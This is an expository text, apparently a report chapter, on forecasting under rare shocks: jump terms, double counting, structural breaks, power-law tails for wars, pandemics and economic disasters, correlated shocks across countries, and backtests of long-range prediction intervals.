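Choosing the prior still requires some judgement. Susmann and Alkema set it so that about 0.5% of country-periods would contain a shock and about one in ten large shocks would reduce life expectancy by more than 20 years. Their results hardly changed when they tried priors that put the share of country-periods with a shock between 0.05% and 3.3%.

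The interval widths imply that the typical ordinary deviation over five years was roughly 2.1 years without shock terms and 0.9 years with them. Variance depends on squared deviations, so a small number of catastrophes accounted for more than four-fifths of the variance in the model without shock terms. That model applied the inflated noise everywhere, and its 80% intervals were on average 7.64 years wide in Europe and 7.55 years wide in Africa. Most countries have no crisis in most periods, which explains why those intervals contained nearly all outcomes.

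The narrower intervals came much closer to the stated 80% coverage, but the test period was quiet. Of the 121 outcomes, 91 fell inside the intervals, 24 above and 6 below. A well-calibrated 80% interval would have about 12 on each side. Shocks lower life expectancy, so they would cause misses on the low side, which had half the expected number. In Europe, 10 of the 35 countries ended above their intervals and none below. Susmann and Alkema attribute the misses on the high side to how the model handles long periods of stagnation, which is unrelated to shocks.

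The test also left out the events most likely to produce outcomes outside the narrower intervals. Besides COVID-19, it excluded 38 countries with HIV/AIDS epidemics, because modelling them requires other methods. The narrower interval extends about 1.6 years below its centre and the wider one about 3.8 years, so a loss of two years throughout a five-year period would put a country at the centre of the narrower interval outside it, but not outside the wider one. According to Liu and Zhou, life expectancy at age 35 in the United States fell by 2 to 2.5 years at the height of the pandemic. That is a yearly figure, and the five-year average would be smaller, but a pandemic affects many countries at once.

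The narrower interval also leaves little room for shocks, even though the model includes them. At 3.3% per period, the highest frequency in Susmann and Alkema's trials, only about 6.5% of ten-year forecasts would contain a shock, which is less than the 10% of outcomes that an 80% interval leaves below its lower edge. For every country, the intervals they published for 2095–2100 are also narrower with shock terms than without them.

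The narrower intervals therefore do look more accurate than they are because the period was quiet, and over a longer stretch of history they would probably contain fewer than 75% of outcomes. But the wider intervals are not right either, because they extend as far up as down and so use past wars in some countries as grounds to allow for an extra 3.8 years of life expectancy within a decade. A better use of the model would be to publish the narrower interval as the range for ordinary times and state the chance and likely size of a shock separately.

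### Counting the same crisis twice

If past crises have already inflated the noise estimate, adding a jump term counts them twice. Suppose the imaginary country's past century had contained two permanent losses of 20 points, the number expected from a 2% yearly chance. Ordinary growth still averaged 2 points with a standard deviation of 2, but growth over all 100 years averaged 1.6 points with a standard deviation of 3.4.

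| Method | Centre in year 50 | Standard deviation | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary years and losses modelled separately | 80 | 26 | 34 to 120 |
| Losses left in the noise, no jump term | 80 | 30 | 31 to 129 |
| Losses left in the noise and a jump term added | 60 | 36 | 0 to 117 |

The measured average growth of 1.6 already includes the effect of past losses, so adding them again counts them twice. This lowers the centre by 20 points and widens the interval so much that its lower end is today's income, meaning no growth in 50 years.

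Leaving the losses in the noise does little harm at this horizon. The upper end of the interval is 9 points too high because the noise is symmetrical, but the lower end is nearly right. The error is more serious one year ahead, where the 90% interval for growth would run from −4.1 to 7.3 points instead of from −1.7 to 5.3 and would contain the outcome about 97% of the time. Susmann and Alkema found the same fault in their model without shock terms.

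In the original example, adding the shock does not count any variation twice, because the record cannot include a permanent loss of 20 points. One such loss in a century would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 2, which is all the variation the record contains. The 2% yearly chance of a loss therefore has to come from another source, such as the history of other countries. That chance is compatible with the record, since it gives a 13% probability of a century without a loss.

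Estimating the ordinary part and the shocks together from the same data is the safest way to avoid double counting. Liu and Zhou did this, then checked the result by fitting the model without jumps to the years up to 2019 and with jumps to the years up to 2023. The ordinary part came out almost the same. When they fitted the model without jumps to the whole period, part of the pandemic's effect ended up in the long-term trend.

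But their model allows only one jump in the sample, and the pandemic is that jump. Deaths from the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s and 1990s belong to the infectious-disease group, so they remain in the ordinary part of the model. A forecaster who added a separate term for new epidemics of that kind would count AIDS twice.

A second remedy corrects the drift. Liu and Zhou describe a 2006 model by Cox, Lin and Wang in which mortality jumps are permanent. Each year, the model subtracts the average effect of the jumps from the drift, so the jumps widen the range without moving its centre. In the example, ordinary growth rises from the measured 1.6 points to 2.0, because losses reduce growth by an average of 0.4 points a year. The correction is right only if the measured average includes the losses. If the forecaster measured growth over a period without losses, adding them should lower the centre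 of the forecast.

Double-counting a risk is hardest to notice when someone else made the original forecast. For example, past crises have already widened the United Nations' life expectancy ranges, so a planner who adds an allowance for pandemics to one of them counts at least part of that risk twice.

### Simulating future trend breaks

A jump term can also act on the growth rate to produce trend breaks. Suppose the imaginary country has a 2% chance each year that its trend growth changes permanently, by an amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The trend breaks then add 1,717 to the variance in year 50, as much as a drift that changes randomly every year with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

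The two forecasts have the same standard deviation, 44 points, but different shapes. A wandering drift changes the trend on every path, whereas with rare breaks, 36% of paths have no break in 50 years and a few have several large ones. Rare breaks therefore put more probability near the centre and in the far tails.

*Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) shows how to estimate the frequency and size of future breaks from past ones. The details here come from the 2004 working paper of the same title, which applied the method to monthly interest rates on three-month US Treasury bills from 1947 to 1997. The data supported six breaks, dividing the period into seven stretches, each with its own average rate, speed of return to that average and volatility.

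Pesaran and colleagues treat the seven sets of values as draws from one common distribution. If the stretches resemble each other, this distribution is narrow, and past stretches are a good guide to what follows the next break. The more they differ, the wider the distribution and the forecast.

In each simulated month, the method either keeps the current values or, with a small probability, draws new ones from the common distribution. The new values can be more extreme than any in the record. At longer horizons, more of the simulated paths have had a break, so the forecast depends less on the current values and more on the common distribution. The method also allows for uncertainty about the number of past breaks by averaging over models with different numbers, although here the average was almost identical to the forecast from the model with six breaks.

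They tested the method by using data up to December 1997 to forecast the interest rate for each of the next 60 months. Rates fell steeply after 2000. The method's typical error (the root mean squared error) was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model fitted to the whole past without breaks and 2.00 for one fitted only to the latest five years. In 2001 and 2002, the actual rate was in the outer 10% of the forecast distribution about two-thirds of the time for a version that ruled out new breaks, and never for the version that allowed them.

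The result is impressive but rests on one series, one starting date and one large fall in interest rates, so the 60 forecasts are closer to one test than to 60 separate ones. Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to allowing for breaks. Pesaran and colleagues suggest the method does well because it pulls the values after a new break towards the average of past stretches, which often improves forecasts.

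Prophet, a free forecasting program from Facebook, uses a simpler version of the same idea. Taylor and Letham designed it for business data, such as the number of events users create each day (*Forecasting at Scale*, 2017). Prophet fits a trend made of straight segments that meet at many candidate dates, with a prior that keeps the change in slope at most of those dates close to zero. It assumes that the slope will change as often in the future as it did in the past, and by similar amounts.

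Suppose the imaginary country's trend bent four times in 100 years, changing yearly growth by 0.5 points on average, ignoring direction. Prophet's rule then gives each future year a 4% chance of a bend and draws the change in growth from a distribution centred on zero, with the same average size of 0.5 points. The standard deviation in year 50 is 33 points, compared with 14 for a trend that never bends.

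A weakness of the rule is that it counts every candidate date as a bend, including those where the trend hardly changed. If the forecaster had allowed 25 candidate dates and the trend had bent at only four of them, the rule would give a 25% yearly chance of a bend with an average size of 0.08 points. The total past bending is the same, but the standard deviation in year 50 falls from 33 points to 18 because many small bends tend to cancel out, unlike a few large ones.

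Taylor and Letham consider it a fairly strong assumption that the trend will keep changing as it has in the past, so they do not expect the intervals to have exactly the stated coverage. They recommend the intervals partly as a way to detect overfitting. If the forecaster gives the trend too much freedom to change, it fits every small fluctuation in the past data, and the simulated futures then spread so widely that the overfitting is easy to see.

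## Estimating how often shocks come and how large they are

The jump term in the example assumed a 2% chance each year of a 20-point loss. A forecaster has to estimate both numbers from past shocks, but the record for a single country or a single kind of disaster usually has only a few, and sometimes none.

### When the record holds few events or none

Suppose the imaginary country has 80 years of records for some kind of disaster, and none has happened. Dividing events by years gives a rate of zero, which is implausible. The record is evidence against high rates. If the yearly chance were 3.7%, only about one country in 20 would get through 80 years without an event. But every low rate fits the record well. Over the next 50 years, a yearly chance of 3.7% means an 85% chance of at least one event, while a yearly chance of 0.1% means a 5% chance.

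Statisticians narrow this down with a prior on the yearly rate. They weight every possible rate by the prior and by how probable it makes 80 quiet years, then average the forecasts that the different rates imply. For a standard family of priors, the chance of at least one event in the next 50 years is

1 − (80/130)^*a*

where 80 is the length of the record, 130 is the record plus the forecast period, and *a* depends on the prior. Setting *a* to 1 means that the forecaster considered every rate equally likely beforehand, and the answer is 38%. Setting it to ½ gives the Jeffreys prior, a common default that leans towards low rates, and the answer is 22%.

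Both answers are defensible. With *n* events on record, the exponent is *n* + *a*, so the prior has the same effect as adding half an event or a whole event to the real ones. When there are no real events, the whole count comes from the prior. With one event in 80 years the two answers are 52% and 62%, and with five they are 93% and 95%. A forecaster with an empty record should therefore publish both figures, or a range that covers them, and then look for more events.

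A forecaster can find more events in a longer record or in other countries. Smaller events of the same kind can also be used if the forecaster knows how quickly such events become rarer as they get larger.

### Heavy tails

Under the normal curve, large values become rare very quickly. Under a power law, the chance that an event exceeds size *x* is

(*m*/*x*)^α

for sizes above some minimum *m*. The tail exponent α sets how heavy the tail is, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. At α = 0.5, events ten times as large are only about three times as rare, and this holds at every size.

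Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, illustrates power laws by imagining that Americans' heights followed one, with the same average as now, 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people in random order would see a long run of tiny heights and then a single giant who sharply raised the average.

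This makes the largest past event a poor guide to the largest future one. If conditions stay the same, the next 100 years have an even chance of breaking the record of the last 100. Under the normal curve, a new record is usually only slightly more extreme than the old one. A century's worst year of growth is typically 2.5 standard deviations below average, and a year that beats it is typically about a tenth further below average. Under a power law, half of all record-breaking events are at least 2^(1/α) times as large as the old record. For wars, with a tail exponent of about 0.53, that factor is 3.7. The Second World War caused 16.6 million battle deaths in the data that Clauset uses, so a war that exceeded it would have an even chance of causing more than 61 million. Simulations that redraw past events at random never produce a war larger than the largest in the data.

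The average size of past shocks is unreliable because one extreme event can dominate it. The median war between states since 1823 caused 7,900 battle deaths, but the Second World War alone adds 175,000 to the average of the 95 wars on record. When the tail exponent α is 1 or less, a pure power law has an infinite average, so the average of the data never settles down as more events are recorded. Real death tolls cannot exceed the world's population, so the true average is finite, but any estimate of it depends on the assumed ceiling. With the exponent for wars, raising the ceiling from 100 million deaths to 8 billion makes the estimated average about eight times as large.

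A power law with α above 1 has a finite mean, but a sample average can still be a very unreliable estimate of it. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, consider a power law with α of about 1.13, in which a fifth of the cases account for four-fifths of the total. Estimating its mean as reliably as 30 observations estimate the mean of a normal distribution would take 100 trillion observations.

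### Wars

Clauset's 2018 study covers the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. The 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law. Clauset reports a density exponent of 1.53, which is always one higher than the tail exponent used here. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars are consistent with a constant yearly chance of a new one.

These findings allow a rough estimate by hand. Wars of at least 7,061 deaths came about 28 times a century. The power law gives each a 1.6% chance of reaching the toll of the Second World War, so the expected number of wars that large is 0.46 per century, and the chance of at least one is 37%. Clauset's own figure is higher, at 43%, probably because he averages over many possible exponents instead of using only the best one. Raising or lowering the exponent by its standard error of 0.07 changes the hand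 estimate to 23% or 55%.

The estimate assumes that the chance of a great war has not changed since 1823. Many historians and political scientists disagree, because the great powers have not fought each other on that scale since 1945. They call this period the long peace. Clauset counted the largest quarter of wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. On average, one began every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939, but only every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. He then simulated many histories in which the distribution of war sizes never changed, keeping the real starting dates and drawing each war's size at random from the real sizes. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the long peace.

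Clauset also extended the simulations into the future to see when the long peace would become convincing evidence of change. If large wars continue at the post-1940 rate, that will take about 100 years from 2003. With no large wars at all, it would happen only a few decades sooner.

Cirillo and Taleb came to a similar view in 2016 from records spanning many centuries. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives their estimate of the average wait for a conflict with at least 10 million casualties, which is 136 years. At that rate, the probability of going 70 years without one is about 60%. Scaling up past casualties to match world population growth reduces the average wait to 52 years and the probability to 26%. Clauset objects to this scaling because it assumes that violence grows in proportion to population, and there is little evidence that it does.

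In the book, the waits between great wars differ from their mean by an average of 267 years, while a constant rate would produce an average difference of about 100 years. Great wars may therefore come in clusters. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, a 2023 study, finds that the gaps between conflicts from 1816 to 2014 also follow a power law, which would make long quiet spells more common than they would be at a constant rate.

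Researchers have proposed several dates for a change in the pattern of wars. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), statisticians in Oslo replied to Clauset that the clearest change came in 1965. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) gives 1950 as the best estimate, with 1939 and 1965 also likely. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists the 1830s, 1910 and 1994 as dates from other studies. These widely scattered dates suggest that the signal in the data is weak. People have also declared a decline too early before. *Forecasting* quotes the historian Henry Buckle, who in 1858 thought the decline of war obvious to any reader of European history.

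Clauset's test shows that the data cannot yet prove a change in the pattern of wars after 1945, and he acknowledges that 95 wars give the test little power to detect one. A forecaster can give weight to both possibilities now, without waiting a century for the question to be settled. If it seems equally likely that the rate of wars on the scale of the Second World War stayed the same or halved after 1945, the chance of at least one in the next century is the average of 43% and 25%, or 34%.

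*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) attributes the heavy tail to escalation, using yearly battle deaths in conflicts from 1946 to 2008. Each additional year of fighting carried about a 10% risk that the yearly toll would double and a 1% risk that it would grow tenfold or more. Falls of the same size were about equally likely, except in large civil wars, which tended to de-escalate. Simulated wars without escalation never became large enough to match the historical record.

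Because escalation matters so much, a war's size in its first year is a poor guide to its final size. For a hypothetical civil war starting in 2025 in the United States, China, India or Nigeria, most simulated death tolls fall between 1,000 and 1 million. There is less evidence on wars between states, which made up only 22 of the conflicts with yearly data.

### Pandemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, estimate the size of epidemics separately from their frequency. They measure size, or intensity, as deaths per year per thousand people in the world, using 182 epidemics between 1600 and 1945 with known death tolls. They leave out later epidemics because vaccines and treatments cut many of them short. The sizes of the largest epidemics follow a power law with a tail exponent of 0.71.

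Marani and colleagues assume that this distribution of sizes has not changed since 1600, but they let the frequency vary, because the yearly number of new epidemics has varied ninefold since then. They estimate today's frequency from the years 2000 to 2019. At that frequency, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza should come about once in 879 years, and one as intense as COVID-19 about once in 129 years. Detailed modelling suggests that without restrictions COVID-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. An epidemic of that intensity should come once in 523 years, so an eightfold increase in intensity makes it only four times rarer. The chance of living through one in a 100-year lifetime is 17%. If new diseases emerged three times as often, in line with recent trends, the chance would be 44%.

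Marani and colleagues originally estimated the wait for an epidemic like COVID-19 at 59 years, with a 95% range of 55 to 64. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) raised the estimate to 129 years, far outside that range. The range allowed only for errors of up to 50% in each historical figure, not for a mistake in the calculation.

It also leaves out chance variation in the number of epidemics. The corrected results imply only about six new epidemics in the 20 years used to estimate today's frequency, and a count of six has a sampling error of about 40%. The corrected figure of 0.8% a year falls within Liu and Zhou's very wide range for the United States.

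More recently, researchers have tried to rely less on past death tolls. *Global health 2050*, a 2024 report, describes an assessment by Madhav and colleagues, who used historical and biological data to simulate tens of thousands of respiratory pandemics from the moment a disease passes from animals to people. Such a model can include modern travel and medicine, which a record ending in 1945 does not reflect. But it needs an estimate for each step it simulates, and data on how often animal diseases start to spread among people are sparse too.

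### Economic disasters

Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, define a disaster as a peak-to-trough fall of at least 10% in a country's consumption or GDP per person. They found 95 consumption disasters in 24 countries and 152 GDP disasters in 36 countries. The average fall was 22% for consumption and 21% for GDP, over about three and a half years.

To get a yearly probability, they divided the number of disasters by the number of normal years, meaning those with no disaster already under way. For GDP this is 152 divided by 4,123, or 3.7%, and for consumption it is 3.6%. These estimates depend heavily on how a disaster is defined. Counting only falls of at least 15% lowers the GDP figure to 1.9%, close to the 2% in the example. Smoothing the data first, so that only persistent declines count, reduces the number of GDP disasters from 152 to 70.

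Missing data bias the estimates because countries often stop collecting statistics during a catastrophe. An earlier, widely used dataset showed smooth growth in Mexico through its revolution and a straight line for Germany from 1944 to 1946. Barro and Ursúa replaced many such figures and dropped countries with gaps. Dropping them probably still makes disasters look rarer than they were, because countries such as Malaysia and Singapore suffered badly in the Second World War and their missing years almost certainly contained disasters.

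As with wars, it is hard to tell whether the chance of a consumption disaster has changed. Since the Second World War, the rich countries in the data have had only nine, four of them in Iceland. With about 20 countries and almost 60 years, that is less than 1% a year for each country. Poorer countries had 29 in the same period.

A newer study, *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* by Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, estimates that consumption falls by about 30% on average in a disaster. Roughly half of that is later reversed, leaving a lasting loss of about 15%. *Disasters Everywhere* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2020) finds that growth in advanced economies has had heavy tails since 1870 and that even ordinary recessions resemble small disasters. If so, the 10% threshold is only a convenient cutoff, and forecasters should avoid treating all smaller falls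 as normal noise.

The table converts the three records into the chance of at least one event in 50 years, assuming that the yearly chance stays constant.

| Event | Estimate by | Yearly chance | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| War between states as deadly as the Second World War | Clauset | 0.6% | 25% |
| Conflict with at least 10 million casualties | Cirillo and Taleb | 0.7% | 31% |
| The same, with past casualties scaled to today's population | Cirillo and Taleb | 1.9% | 62% |
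| Epidemic as intense as COVID-19 | Marani and colleagues | 0.8% | 32% |
| Epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza | Marani and colleagues | 0.1% | 6% |
| Fall of at least 10% in one country's GDP per person | Barro and Ursúa | 3.7% | 85% |
| Fall of at least 15% in one country's GDP per person | Barro and Ursúa | 1.9% | 62% |

### The dispute over COVID-19 forecasts

In 2020 the International Institute of Forecasters invited two groups to debate what forecasts of a heavy-tailed event are good for. In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) blamed the failed forecasts on causes including poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and selective reporting. According to the institute's summary, *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), Ioannidis thought the forecasts had been too pessimistic, but that governments still needed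 forecasts and better data for decisions costing billions.

Taleb and colleagues reject single-number forecasts. Cirillo and Taleb had found a tail exponent below 1 in data on 72 past pandemics with more than 1,000 deaths, which means the average toll cannot be estimated from data. Taleb and colleagues explain that such a tail can arise because epidemics grow exponentially, so small errors in the growth rate become huge errors in the total. Cases that grow by 10% a day, compounded continuously, multiply by about 400 in 60 days, while at 12% they multiply by about 1,300. If the uncertainty about the total growth over a period follows an exponential distribution, the number of cases follows a power law.

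They add that people's response to a forecast can stop it from coming true. If a warning of 100,000 cases a day leads people to stay at home, a lower count does not show that the warning was wrong. This weakens the charge that forecasts were too pessimistic, but it also makes it hard to show that any particular warning was right.

Ioannidis and colleagues replied that the sample of 72 pandemics has selection bias, because tens of millions of outbreaks with a couple of deaths must have gone unrecorded. Taleb and colleagues answered that studying extremes requires a list of extremes, and that random subsets of 30 pandemics gave similar exponents.

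Both sides have a point, because they are discussing different quantities. Unrecorded tiny outbreaks do not affect how sizes are distributed among pandemics that pass 1,000 deaths, but they matter greatly for the chance that a new outbreak becomes a pandemic. The test with random subsets would also fail to detect a bias if historians recorded the largest pandemics but missed many with a few thousand deaths, because every subset would then make the tail look heavier than it is.

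In *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman largely sided with Taleb, writing that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard". Taleb and colleagues consider even this too optimistic, because past data rarely contain the extremes that matter most. But they accept that forecasters can estimate the probability of exceeding a given threshold. A prediction interval requires only such probabilities, which exist even when the average is infinite. The objection about missing extremes applies much more strongly to the average over the worst 5% of paths, which insurers report. For a death toll with a tail exponent below 1, that average depends mostly on the maximum toll the forecaster assumes.

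Later tests support the complaint about accuracy, at least for short-range forecasts. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the models listed by the CDC did no better than assuming that case numbers would stay the same. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead. When cases were growing fast, the 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes. The forecasts were least reliable in these periods, when planners needed them most, which suggests that intervals based on calm periods do not help much. Neither study tested forecasts of the pandemic's final toll, which is what Taleb and colleagues call unforecastable.

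### Shocks that strike many countries at once

A forecast for the world, or for a group of countries, also has to specify whether shocks hit countries at the same time. Suppose 20 countries of equal size each face the same risk. If shocks strike them independently, good luck in some countries tends to offset bad luck in others, and the standard deviation of their average is about a fifth (1/√20) of a single country's. If the same shock always strikes all 20, the average varies as much as one country does.

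Most real cases fall in between. If σ is each country's standard deviation, ρ is the correlation between any two countries and *n* is the number of countries, then

variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If the correlation between countries is only 0.25, the standard deviation of a 20-country average is still 54% of a single country's. With 200 countries it is about 50%, and adding more cannot bring it below 50%.

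In the imaginary country, ordinary variation and the permanent 20-point losses together gave a standard deviation of 26 points in year 50. For 20 such countries, the standard deviation of average income is 6 points if everything is independent, and 20 points if the ordinary variation is independent but the losses always strike together. In the second case, a forecaster who simulated each country separately and added up the results would publish a world range less than a third as wide as it should be. Checking the individual country ranges would not reveal the problem, because each would look fine.

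The historical record fits shocks shared across countries much better than independent ones. In Barro and Ursúa's fullest list of consumption disasters, 61 of 131 coincided with the two world wars or the Great Depression. Their calculations treat each country's history as independent information, though they acknowledge that wars, financial crises and epidemics cross borders. Nakamura and colleagues instead allow disasters to strike several countries at once.

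Shared shocks also reduce the amount of evidence in the record. Twenty countries with 80 quiet years each provide 1,600 years of evidence if their risks are independent, but only 80 if every shock strikes all of them. For the world economy, counting three global disasters in the 137 years from 1870 to 2006 may be more realistic than counting 61 national ones. The formula for sparse records then gives a 66% or 71% chance of another global disaster in the next 50 years, depending on the prior.

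### Kinds of event with no record

All these estimates need a list of past events of the same kind. Suppose a new technology might cause a catastrophe and has been in use for five years without one. The formula for an empty record gives a 70% or 91% chance of a catastrophe in the next 50 years. The figure is high because five quiet years are very weak evidence against high rates, and a shorter record would make it higher. The calculation would give the same answer for any danger someone thought of five years ago, however far-fetched.

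A power law extrapolates from the sizes of known kinds of event, so it does not solve this problem. Clauset's exponent gives a probability for a war three times as deadly as the Second World War only on the assumption that the process behind past wars would also produce that one. Taleb and colleagues doubt the equivalent assumption for pandemics, because faster and denser travel makes the intervals between past pandemics a poor guide to present risk. An event of a new kind, as the industrial revolution would have been to a forecaster in 1700, has no past sizes to fit a power law to, so forecasters have to estimate its probability from what they know about how it could happen.

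## Testing whether long-range intervals are wide enough

Records of past wars, pandemics and depressions give only a rough estimate of the chance of the next one. A forecaster who has built such an estimate into an interval needs to check the interval. Waiting fifty years for the outcome is impractical, so forecasters usually run a backtest. They pick a past year, make a forecast using only data up to that year, and check whether the later outcome fell inside the interval. They repeat this from many starting years and compare the coverage rate, which is the share of outcomes that fell inside their intervals, with the stated probability.

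Suppose the forecaster for the imaginary country has 100 years of data and needs at least 50 of them to estimate a model. Ten-year forecasts can then start in any year from 50 to 90, which makes 41 forecasts, but a 50-year forecast can start only in year 50.

### Scoring width and misses together

Coverage alone does not penalize useless width, as the example of the two weather forecasters showed. The interval score, which goes back to the statistician Robert Winkler in 1972, charges for width as well as for misses:

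score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses the interval

Here α is the probability that the interval leaves out, and lower scores are better. An 80% interval leaves out 0.2, so each point of distance outside the interval adds 10 to the score. The multiplier is 6.25 for a 68% interval and 40 for a 95% interval.

With these multipliers, a forecaster gets the best average score by publishing the interval that matches the true probabilities. Lowering the bottom edge of an 80% interval by one point always adds one point to the penalty, but removes ten whenever the outcome lies well below the edge. This improves the average score as long as the chance of an outcome below the edge is more than one in ten, the share that an 80% interval should leave on each side.

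The table gives the average scores of two 80% intervals for the imaginary country's income in year 50. The narrow one comes from a random walk with a known drift, and the wide one from a drift that wanders by 0.2 points a year.

| How growth really behaves | Narrow interval (82 to 118) | Wide interval (44 to 156) |
|---|---|---|
| Drift is fixed | 50 | 112 |
| Drift wanders | 234 | 154 |

A score means little on its own, but it can rank forecasts of the same outcome. Keilman (2020), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Population Forecasts*, points out that when the outcome falls inside the interval, the score does not depend on the interval's stated probability. If one forecaster publishes an interval as a 67% range and another publishes the same interval as an 80% range, both get the same score, although the second made the bolder claim. His modified score multiplies the width by α, so the 80%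 forecaster gets a smaller penalty for width.

### Six models and 150 years of data

Lunsford and West ran the broadest backtest of long-range economic forecasts so far. They used 136 yearly series, covering ten economic variables in 7 to 18 countries each, most of them from the 1870s to 2020. For income per person, the first forecast used data for 1871–1918 and covered average growth over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. They then moved forward one year at a time, re-estimating the models and making new forecasts, until the data ran out. They ran the whole test twice, once using all the data up to the year of the forecast and once using only the latest 48 years.

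In 92 of the series, values tend to return to an average. These series cover growth in income per person, productivity, population and money, as well as inflation and stock returns. The other 44 series wander for long periods. They cover short-term and long-term interest rates, exchange rates adjusted for inflation, and the share of investment in GDP.

Three of the six models are simple. The first treats each year as an independent draw around a fixed average, which for income growth is the random walk with drift. In the second, part of any departure from the average carries over to the next year, so departures fade. The third is a random walk in the variable itself, so for income growth the drift wanders freely. The other three are Müller and Watson's models based on slow waves, with persistence *d* set to 0, set to 1, or treated as unknown.

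The table shows the median coverage, in percent, of intervals that should contain 68% of outcomes.

| Model | Returning series, 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | Wandering series, 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent years | 50 | 42 | 27 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Fading departures | 70 | 66 | 54 | 55 | 40 | 31 |
| Random walk | 95 | 98 | 100 | 70 | 72 | 78 |
| Müller and Watson, *d* = 0 | 64 | 58 | 49 | 35 | 22 | 12 |
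| Müller and Watson, *d* unknown | 73 | 67 | 58 | 56 | 39 | 33 |
| Müller and Watson, *d* = 1 | 77 | 86 | 92 | 63 | 61 | 64 |

For returning series, the model with fading departures and the one with unknown *d* were reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years. For wandering series, the random walk was the best choice at both horizons, though its coverage at 25 years varied greatly between series. Lunsford and West accepted it at 25 years because the outcomes were spread fairly evenly over its whole forecast distribution.

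No model was well calibrated at 50 years for either kind of series. The model with unknown *d* was probably the best for returning series, but its coverage was below 32% in a quarter of cases and above 81% in another quarter. Some medians in the 50-year columns are close to 68%, such as the 64% for wandering series at *d* = 1, but coverage was far too low for some of the individual series and far too high for others.

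The results also show that forecasters have to judge what kind of series they are forecasting, even when they use the model that treats persistence as unknown. For wandering series, that model's intervals contained only 56% of outcomes at 10 years and 39% at 25 years.

Interval scores confirm that the random walk's intervals are needlessly wide for returning series. At 50 years, they were typically 24 times as wide as those from the model with independent years, and their scores were about eight times as bad. The other models scored about the same as each other, even when their coverage differed. At 25 years, the model with independent years scored as well as the one with fading departures, although its "68%" intervals contained only 42% of outcomes, compared with 66% for the other model. Its intervals were a third narrower, which offset the penalty for the extra misses. A planner who relies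 on the stated 68% should therefore check coverage as well as the score.

### How much evidence a century provides

The 50-year income forecasts start in every year from 1919 to 1971, which gives 53 for each country. But the forecasts from 1919 and 1920 share 49 of their 50 years, and at most two of the 53 forecast periods can be chosen without overlap. There are four non-overlapping periods at 25 years and ten at 10 years. Lunsford and West tested 68% intervals because outcomes outside a 90% or 95% interval are too rare to count in so short a record.

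With two independent windows, even a perfect 68% interval would contain both outcomes 46% of the time, one outcome 44% of the time and neither 10% of the time, so coverage in single countries would vary widely whatever the model. Combining countries adds less information than their number suggests, because they share the same century's shocks. If hits in any two of 17 countries had a correlation of 0.25, the 17 would provide as much information as about 3.4 independent countries, and two windows for each would provide as much as about seven independent forecasts. Measured coverage would then have a standard error of about 18 percentage points. The 54% and 58% from the two best models for returning series are within one standard error of 68%, so the backtest cannot show whether these models are right or wrong at 50 years.

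The 27 forecasts that start by 1945 cover at least part of the Second World War, and the 26 that start later cover none of it. In effect, the test contains one half-century with a world war and one without, and nobody knows whether that is the right proportion for the next century. The data used for estimation also matter, as Müller and Watson's example of a forecast made in 1946 shows. Even in 1971, the latest 48 years of data included the Great Depression and a world war.

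A backtest can also make a model look better than it is. Lunsford and West used the latest revised figures, which a forecaster in 1919 did not have, and the economists who designed the models already knew how the twentieth century had turned out. None of the six models has a jump term, and models with structural change remain to be tested.

### The record of population forecasts

Population forecasts provide a different kind of evidence, because the UN has published them since the 1950s, before anyone knew the outcomes. In 1958 the UN forecast 6.28 billion people for the year 2000, 3.6% above its later estimate. *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a review by a US National Research Council panel, found that every UN forecast for that year was too high, by 2.8% on average. Errors for single countries, in UN and World Bank forecasts together, averaged 4.8% after 5 years and 17% after 30. World errors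 are much smaller because forecasts that are too high for some countries offset those that are too low for others. Bulatao's *Visible and Invisible Sources of Error in World Population Projections* and a review by the research website Our World in Data later also found the world forecasts fairly accurate.

Some of the largest errors came from shocks. Migrants moved suddenly to oil-rich countries or fled wars, and forecasters got even the direction of net migration right only 60% of the time. Their 20-year forecasts of life expectancy in sub-Saharan Africa were almost five years too high, partly because of HIV/AIDS. In the former Soviet Union, life expectancy stayed between 67.5 and 69.5 years after 1970, although forecasters assumed in every forecast that it would rise.

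The panel also checked how often the actual population fell between the UN's low and high variants from 1965 to 1995. The world population did so in 70% of cases overall, about half the time in forecasts of 5 or 10 years and almost always in forecasts of 15 years or more. The populations of seven large regions did so less than 20% of the time at 5 years and about 40% of the time at 20 years or more. The National Research Council attributes this pattern to how the UN built the variants. The high variant assumes that fertility is higher than expected in every country at once, so the world range makes no allowance for country errors cancelling out. The variants also follow smooth paths, so they are too close together to contain short-term swings.

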